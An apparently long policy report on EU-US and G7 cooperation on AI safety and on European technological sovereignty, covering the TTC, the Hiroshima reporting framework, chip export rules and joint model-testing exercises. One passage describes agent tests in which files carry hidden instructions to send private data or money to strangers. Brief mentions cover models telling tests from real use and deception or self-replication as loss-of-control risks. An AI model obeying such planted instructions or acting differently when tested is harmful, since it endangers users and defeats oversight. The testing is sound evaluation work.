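# EU cooperation with the United States and the G7 on AI safety, and the European pursuit of technological sovereignty

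## The countries, institutions and terms involved

The European Union (EU), a group of 27 countries, relies on artificial intelligence (AI) models, chips and cloud services from abroad, most of them American. Since 2021 its policy on advanced AI has had two aims. The first is safe access to foreign technology, which it has sought in talks with the United States and in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The second is technological sovereignty, the ability to use, control and, if necessary, replace the technology it depends on, without another power being able to withhold it. Both aims became more urgent in June 2026, when a US government order cut off access to two leading models from the American company Anthropic.

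### Frontier models and who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "General" means that one model can handle many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI". A definition based on size soon goes out of date as models improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier models by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) or for compute (the computing capacity used to train and run it). The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, has its own category for the most capable models, "general-purpose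 AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

American companies lead in AI. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also had models ahead of the best Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. First place changes hands often, and Fable 5.2 had only just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. US companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web (2026),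 which is a less lopsided result than the ranking.

Europe's strongest model is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, it scored 38 on the same index in October 2026, which made it the strongest model from outside the United States and China, though at least five Chinese models beat it. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, therefore ranked France third in the world. France is well behind the top two, but the scores give only a rough idea of the gap, because Artificial Analysis changed its method during the autumn and the 38 is not quite comparable with the November scores.

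How a developer releases a model matters as much to a foreign user as how good the model is. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send requests to them. The developer, or a government with authority over it, can end that service suddenly. If the developer instead publishes the parameters, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough compute can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies already released. The strongest open-weight model in November 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. Mistral markets its own open model partly to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

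Governments usually withhold technology through export controls, which are rules that require a government's permission before goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or persons. US controls on advanced chips are an example that affects AI. Chinese developers had partly got round them by renting computing time in data centres elsewhere in Asia. When Washington tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, Zhipu reportedly had to delay its releases, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind the leaders, compared with three to six months before. That estimate also accounts for the defences American developers have built against competitors who train their models on the output of American ones.

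### What "AI safety" refers to

The dangers at issue between the EU, the United States and the G7 are that AI systems could help people with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could act outside human control. AI policy also covers bias, privacy and copyright, but mostly in other negotiations. Bengio and colleagues similarly dropped those subjects from the 2026 edition of their assessment to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI systems. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and China but not the United States, nominated experts to advise them.

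Cyberattacks are the danger with the most evidence. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and that OpenAI restricted the model to security customers it had approved. The browser's maker can repair such flaws, but an intruder who learns of them first can use them to break in. Restricting the model keeps it from intruders, but it also leaves defenders without the best available tool if OpenAI hasn't approved them. This means a US company decides whether a European bank or hospital can use it.

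The evidence on weapons is more indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would give such help.

Loss of control mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using other software, with little human intervention. The World Internet Conference includes deception and self-replication in this category. It holds that misuse has already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood.

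Governments try to learn about such dangers through pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside experts examine a model before the developer releases it. The two bodies mentioned most often are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

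### The layers beneath an AI service

The AI stack is the set of layers that every AI service depends on: energy, chips, data centres and the cloud services that run in them, models, and the applications people use. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides the stack more finely and adds minerals, networks, data and skilled people. A foreign power can apply pressure at any layer, but the effect is faster at some layers than at others. A cloud service or closed model stops working the same day it is cut off. If chip deliveries stop, the chips already in European data centres keep working, and the shortage slows growth.

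### Who can act for Europe

The EU has only the powers that its member countries have given it. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws, but they take effect only after approval by both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments. For example, Parliament decides on the draft Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

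Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise the developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission and has more than 125 staff in six units, one of them for AI safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations of their models and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

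National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the regulatory news service MLex, the AI Office oversees model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while market surveillance authorities in each country oversee most AI systems that companies build and sell. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would centralise enforcement further, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on the package in May 2026. A board with a representative from every member state coordinates the national authorities and advises on policy.

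ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, works under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It gives advice, helps national authorities prepare for attacks and drafts certification schemes for digital products, but it does not supervise AI developers.

Under Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national security is the "sole responsibility of each Member State". If criminals used an American model to break into a power grid in one EU country, the AI Office could question the developer about the model's safeguards, and ENISA could help other countries look for the same weakness. But the country under attack would be responsible for the intelligence work and for any exchange of secrets with Washington. An American official who wants to discuss model safety with Europe therefore has one counterpart for the law and 27 for security, and some of those countries have far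 more capable security services than others.

### The G7

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its leaders have met every year since the 1970s, at first to discuss the economic troubles that followed the oil crisis and now to discuss almost any global matter, including digital technology. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) states that the G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One of the seven countries holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite. France held it in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

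The European Commission joined G7 meetings in 1977, and the EU has taken full part since 1981 as what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "nonenumerated" member, one that does not count towards the seven. The presidents of the European Council (the body of EU heads of state and government) and the Commission represent it. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, these were António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen, according to the European Council's *President Costa to travel to Évian, France for the G7 summit* (2026). The EU never holds the G7 presidency, so it cannot set the agenda. France, Germany and Italy are also members in their own right, while the other 24 EU countries are represented only through the EU.

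G7 statements are not legally binding. No court or inspector enforces them, so a government that acts against a statement it signed faces political consequences at most. The same is true of the group's main work on AI, the Hiroshima Process, which since 2023 has produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The French Foreign Ministry stresses that the G7's informality lets leaders talk frankly in a small group. Leaders can also agree on matters for which no parliament would have ratified a treaty in time.

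### Rival meanings of technological sovereignty

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* officially defined technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The Commission adds that this does not mean isolation or protectionism. The definition is broad enough to allow quite different policies, and officials use the term in at least three senses.

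The first is European ownership. The Commission wants "homegrown industrial capacity" and progress towards a full European stack. The European Parliament's resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (January 2026) defines sovereignty as the capacity to design, develop and scale up digital technologies, and notes that European companies do not own most of the data centres in Europe.

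Legal control concerns which countries' courts and authorities have power over the data and the machines. The Commission promises that its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI, will keep data under EU jurisdiction from beginning to end. It also describes the application of foreign law to European data as a risk to public order.

Technological sovereignty can also mean the freedom to switch supplier. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, relied on this sense when she presented the plans. In the *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty package*, she said that Europe wants to make its own choices and avoid dependence on single dominant suppliers. This is compatible with buying from American suppliers, provided that the buyer can switch.

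A hospital might run its record system on an American company's cloud in a Frankfurt data centre, with open data formats and a contract it can end at a month's notice. This service meets the switching test but not the ownership test. It only partly meets the test of legal control, because EU data protection law applies in Frankfurt but the parent company must still obey orders from the US government. A European supplier would meet the ownership test, but would fail the switching test if it stored the records in a format no competitor could read. Ownership also depends on which layer of the technology is considered. Mistral is a French company, but it trained Large 4 on chips from the American firm Nvidia, as Tom's Hardware noted.

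The draft Cloud and AI Development Act uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages without defining either word, by the count in Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*. Instead, it sets out four levels of protection for the public sector. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists them, from lowest to highest, as infrastructure located in the EU; demonstrated independence from non-EU countries; EU ownership, control and staff; and full control of the supply chain. This is arguably more practical than a definition, since a town library and a defence ministry do not need the same protection, but someone must still decide which services belong on which level.

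Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, a study for the Atlantic Council in Washington, argue that the term is so vague that everyone can define it to suit their own case, which has made it inflammatory across the Atlantic. The definition matters to American firms because ownership rules would shut them out of some contracts, whereas rules on switching would let them compete. Tanner and colleagues treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and think almost no country can be independent at every layer. Their two institutes, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, disclose donations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. These companies have an interest in that conclusion, but this does not affect whether the point about supply chains is correct.

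If full independence is out of reach, at least for now, how can the EU depend on foreign developers and still protect itself, both from the risks their models pose and from losing access to them? And what can cooperation with the United States and the G7 provide that the EU could not get from its own laws and industry?

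## 2021 to 2024: the first channels for cooperation on AI safety

The EU and the United States began to cooperate on AI in 2021, just after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, a binding law. The United States preferred voluntary guidance. Officials on both sides hoped that this difference would matter less if they first agreed on the science: what the terms mean, how to measure a risk and how to test a model. Most of the arrangements they made over the next few years, with each other and with other allies, were based on that hope, and none were legally binding.

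### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 as a regular meeting of senior politicians, with working groups of officials to prepare and follow up their decisions. At the third meeting, in Maryland in December 2022, two vice-presidents of the Commission met the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). The first working group, on technology standards, covered AI.

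The group's main product was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). It provided for three expert groups, which would work on terminology, standards and tools, and the monitoring and measurement of risks. In the short term, they were to compare the terms in EU and US documents and find international standards that interested both sides. Later, they were to build a public online collection of methods for measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems, a tracker of AI risks that would draw on reported incidents, and tests that both sides could use.

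The roadmap imposed no duties. In almost every promise, the two sides only "intend", "aim" or "expect" to act, and they added that the collection of methods would not constrain either of them as a regulator. The Commission sent the text to the member states under the EU's procedure for non-binding instruments, according to its covering note in the Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The two sides also acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks, whether companies should be legally responsible for having a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. The roadmap left these questions, which any AI law has to settle, to each side and dealt with the vocabulary and measurements that both would need whatever they decided.

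A shared list of terms could save companies a good deal of work. If American guidance and European law define "bias" the same way, a developer can test for it once and use the result in both markets. The experts published a first edition of the list in May 2023 and a longer one in April 2024.

Consumer groups objected before the first edition appeared. While the AI Act was still under negotiation, *The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that definitions agreed between officials could pre-empt the legislators. Too narrow a definition of bias, for instance, might leave out some types of discrimination that the EU addresses. In May 2023, officials from the Commission and from NIST, the US standards agency, told a public meeting that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the TTC would not produce standards, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder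 Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). This was reassuring for anyone who feared that the TTC would do too much, but Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council an important platform whose non-binding nature ultimately limited its impact.

By 2024 the EU and the US each had a public body for advanced AI. At the TTC's sixth meeting, in Leuven in April, they agreed to start a dialogue between these bodies, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Akin's *The EU and US Agree to Increase Cooperation* (2024). The two bodies met in Washington on 11 July, three weeks before the AI Act entered into force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three topics: watermarks and other ways to label AI-generated content, government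 computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, specifically weather modelling.

The result was modest. Both bodies expressed interest in exploring good practice for watermarks, promoting such tools and exchanging more research on the risks of AI-generated content. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control were not among the main topics, although the directors discussed "key risks" in general. New institutions may sensibly begin with easy subjects, and Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, valued the meeting for the trust it built and as a step towards a wider network of partners. But by the time the American institute changed its name and direction the following year, the dialogue had covered mostly easy subjects.

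### The Hiroshima Process: a code and a questionnaire

The G7 took up AI safety at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the fullest account of what followed. In December 2023, the G7's digital ministers adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct, which the leaders then endorsed. The principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for developers, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

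In March 2024, G7 ministers met in Trento and promised to develop a way to monitor whether developers followed the code, working with the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the task as monitoring the code's "voluntary application" by organisations. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

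An organisation that takes part answers 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The sections cover:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and keeps its information secure;
- what it publishes about its AI systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it lets people know that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated content;
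- what it invests in safety research;
- what it does for wider human interests.

Both developers and users of advanced AI can report if they are based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments) or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The first version had no page limit or fixed format.

Nobody checks whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation itself attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. If a company reports that it tests whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, the OECD checks that the answer is there and the link works, but readers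 have only the company's word that the tests took place and were any good.

The only sanction is that the OECD, which lists participants with their names and logos, can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. Since the OECD does not assess the reports, it would probably learn of such a case only from a journalist, a competitor or a regulator. It also stresses that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing it or certifying that it complies with the code.

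### Who has reported, and what readers learned

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 25 for the whole first round. Of the 24, Japanese organisations wrote nine and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No reports came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although their governments had all endorsed the code. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a June 2026 report in the French business magazine Alliancy, called the results modest for an initiative of the main G7 economies. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported, as Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, so the first round did reach the leading American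 developers.

The OECD itself assessed the reports favourably in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds beyond which they add safeguards. Tools such as watermarks were much less common, and mostly larger firms were trying them. Several participants also found the exercise useful internally, because their technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

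Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved, and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. The questionnaire was partly to blame, because it often asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail in their reports and referred readers to their own web pages. Those pages can change, so it is difficult to tell later what a company claimed at the time.

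The reports are also hard to compare because they differ in length and focus. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described the company as a whole, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. About half of the 110 people who answered the survey knew of the framework but not in detail.

Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports. According to the OECD, they feared that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. A company that admits a weakness could indeed score below one that writes vaguely. But Bogen and colleagues point out that without any comparison, a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot see that they are better. They recommend more structured questions, some figures, and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor has checked.

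The OECD adopted some of this in version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new questionnaire has more closed questions and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI, so that each answers only the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many were French companies, whose reports would fill the most conspicuous gap in the first round. Anthropic, which had reported in 2025, was not on the list. Reports received by 1 September 2026 go into the next review, and the OECD has begun to publish early findings from them, including *Governing agentic AI*, on how organisations control their agents. The closed questions should make reports easier to compare, but the OECD still does not verify their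 substance.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was more like a partnership between laboratories. Its founders announced the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched the network in San Francisco that November. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. The AI Office represents the EU, and France has its own seat.

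In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They wrote that they "plan" to do this work and to share results "as appropriate", so a member that found a dangerous ability in a model had no obligation to tell the others. When the network launched, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet (2024).

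The network mainly produced a series of joint testing exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. One of the tests used school mathematics problems that were already too easy for good models. The members chose it anyway because they wanted to find out whether the three institutes would get the same result.

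Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American institute measured 96.4% correct answers for the same model, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three teams exchanged their code and the model's raw answers, and traced the gap to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the text and how long an answer it allowed the model to write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was almost ten points above the British one. There was no error to correct in that case, because the difference came from the Americans' greater effort in writing instructions that helped the model do well.

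This is a problem for governments that want to base rules on test results. Two countries might both require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test of hacking skills. With a gap like the one on the reading test, the same model could score above the threshold in one country and below it in the other. The exercise also showed that exchanging code can remove some of the difference within weeks, without a treaty.

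Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise and published it in February 2025. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to see whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. A third AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but that the human reviewers disagreed with a number of them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that relied on the automatic grades might have concluded that a model was about as safe in Farsi as in English when it wasn't. This is relevant to the EU because it has 24 official languages, and the exercise covered only English and French.

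The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest, and it moved from testing conversation to testing agents. Singapore led one half, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models acted as agents and received tasks together with simulated tools, such as email or a banking service. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and a careful agent would refuse them. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger, which a careful agent would ignore. In a third type, the risk came from an unclear request, such as sending a document to someone who shares a name with another contact. A careful agent would ask which person the user meant.

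The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Models had reached up to 99% in the earlier tests of conversation, but the tasks and models were different, so the drop is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe. The pass rate also mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence, because Seah and colleagues failed agents that refused a harmless task or, in the unclear cases, could not use the tools. The two models used as automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient for most languages. The institutes concluded that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people, which makes large tests slow and expensive.

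The AI Office itself ran tests in the other half of the exercise, on cyberattacks, alongside the British and Australian institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as evidence of the office's technical expertise, and the practice was useful because the office would soon have to evaluate models under the AI Act. The three teams tested two open-weight models on a set of public hacking exercises under varying conditions. One model did worse when the testers raised a setting that makes its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text that the agents could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), brought almost no further successes. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so the models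 may have been more capable than their scores indicate.

The United States helped to analyse the second exercise but was not among the nine participants in the third. It remained a member, and the Australian Government (2025) reports that American representatives attended the members' meeting that month. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had done earlier that year, but its technical work continued much as before.

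All ten founders were still members when the network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and bring out a model's full capabilities. The guide builds partly on guidance from NIST, so American work remains part of the common method. The members have not settled how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues that they should publish as much as possible, except for details that would help someone build weapons, attack computers or bypass a model's safeguards. Those details may be the most important part of the result for a government, and the network has not agreed on who should receive them.

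### The case for voluntary cooperation, and the objection

The founders expected this cooperation to affect law. At the launch of the network, the US government said it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The TTC's roadmap had already outlined how that might work. Agreed terms would help the EU and the US agree on tests, and the tests would inform international standards. Both sides would then use those standards, "as appropriate", as the basis for their technical regulations. A company could build to one standard and sell on both sides of the Atlantic, even though only the EU had a binding law.

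The plan was weak because any government or company could drop out at any step without breaking a rule. Critics were still raising this objection in November 2026, when the research project AI100 criticised international declarations on AI for having neither legal force nor normative effect, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*. AI100 was judging all the summits and agreements since 2023, but its criticism also applies to the G7's code.

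The makers of these arrangements did not claim that they could replace law. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council designed its activities to be compatible with whatever rules each side chose. The OECD describes voluntary reporting as a supplement to regulation that helps companies learn from one another, and hopes that openness will become normal in the industry. Bogen and colleagues think that public reports can reveal which risks a company takes seriously, but doubt that reporting alone will ensure good risk management. Calling reporting a supplement is a fair answer to that doubt where there is a law to supplement. The EU was about to have one for the most capable models, but the United States was not, so the United States had to rely much more on the same voluntary code than the EU did.

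Some evidence suggests that companies' practices did move closer together, but it does not clearly favour voluntary codes. Hersey noticed that companies in the first round of G7 reports often named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that a binding law was shaping answers to a voluntary questionnaire. The reports have no formal effect under EU law in return. The OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer that has answered every question must still satisfy the AI Office separately.

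## January 2025 to May 2026: Washington changes course and Brussels adjusts

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and his administration cared more about building AI quickly, selling it abroad and staying ahead of China than about measuring its risks. The voluntary arrangements of the previous years did not oblige Washington to consult the EU about this change. The EU was now negotiating over tariffs and chips with a government that also objected to its AI law.

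### From safety to innovation

The break became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. France, the EU and dozens of other participants signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders there that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The British institute still went on testing models and later became coordinator of the international network. But the summits were also moving to other subjects. The series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and by February 2026, in New Delhi, it was called the AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi declaration stressed that humanity should share the benefits of AI, according to the European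 Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

In March 2025, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute, and told them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation. It also told CAISI to guard American technology against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. This included the rules of the AI Office, which had opened a dialogue with the institute less than a year earlier.

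CAISI continued to examine models for dangers. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and the United States stayed in the international network. The German Marshall Fund therefore advises Europeans to present joint projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or child safety, and to avoid the label "AI safety". This advice makes sense for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where both governments want to know much the same things about a model. It would not help with discrimination, because they disagree about the substance of that issue.

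### The chip rule and the export strategy

Europe's first shock of 2025 was the AI diffusion rule, an export control that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January. The rule divided the world into three classes. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, a larger group of countries faced stricter licensing and limits on quantity, and rivals such as China faced tight controls or outright denial. It placed EU members in different classes. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) lists Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania among the members that would have faced stricter rules than the rest, despite their strong support for American security initiatives. The supposed criterion was how well a country could stop chip smuggling to China or Russia.

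EU leaders feared that the rule would undermine the single market, in which goods and services move freely. A company with data centres in Germany and Poland, for example, could have installed as many chips as it wanted in Germany but would have faced a limit in Poland.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, said the rule had stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. Calcara and Meyers observe that the bureau did not dwell on relations with Europe. EU governments got the result they wanted, but because Washington had acted for American reasons, they could not count on the same result next time.

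The Action Plan replaced rationing with export promotion. It called for exporting the full American AI stack of chips, models and software, on the theory that the United States is safer when other countries rely on technology that Americans dominate. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls, with closer monitoring of where chips end up, and raised the possibility of trade measures and secondary sanctions (penalties on third parties who help others evade a restriction). Under the plan, European buyers could expect easier access to the best chips, but also more supervision and a dependence that Washington regarded as an advantage.

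The G7 also shifted its emphasis to growth. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, its leaders adopted a statement on AI for prosperity. According to CADE's summary, *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* (2025), the statement deals mainly with getting more people to use AI. The leaders promised to speed up its adoption in public services, help small businesses with computing resources and technical advice, train workers, and reduce the energy used by models and data centres. They continued to support reporting frameworks, which include the Hiroshima questionnaire, but CADE lists no new commitment on cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. The United States accepted this statement after refusing the Paris text four months earlier, so the G7 could still agree on AI when the subject was prosperity.

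### What the EU promised in August 2025

Trump and von der Leyen agreed on the outline of a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides set it out on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). Most of the text is about tariffs. The EU accepted a 15% US tariff on most of its exports, and the US capped its tariff on European semiconductors at the same rate, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

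In the version of the statement published by the US Department of Commerce, the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, but no date is given. The EU also "plans" to cooperate with Washington on technology security rules and to match the American ones. The aim is to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement does not name China, but the South China Morning Post took the phrase to mean China.

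None of this is legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out in its guide to the text. The EU did need legislation to carry out its side of the deal on tariffs. In June 2026, the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's association, reported that the Council had given the deal its final approval. But a law on tariffs does not oblige anyone to buy chips, so the $40 billion remains an intention.

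The promise to buy American chips was probably easy to make, since Calcara and Meyers expect the EU's planned AI gigafactories to rely heavily on American-designed chips anyway. The security requirements could constrain the EU more, because they would tie European rules on who may use a chip to American rules that Washington can change alone. It remains unclear how strictly chip deliveries depend on these requirements. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025), the wording suggests that the chips would not arrive until the EU had improved its safeguards. By contrast, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, spoke of a "steady supply".

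By June 2026 the Commission was treating the statement as a guarantee of access to advanced chips, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The guarantee was weak because the statement was non-binding. The Commission seems to have had doubts too, since it also planned to ask Washington to confirm that access would come without export restrictions.

### The American complaint and the digital omnibus

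The trade statement left most of the dispute over European digital law unresolved. Four days after it was published, Trump threatened more tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he believed discriminated against American technology. Burwell and Propp report that the Commission, France and Germany condemned the threat as a violation of European sovereignty. In Brussels that November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked a possible deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital regulation.

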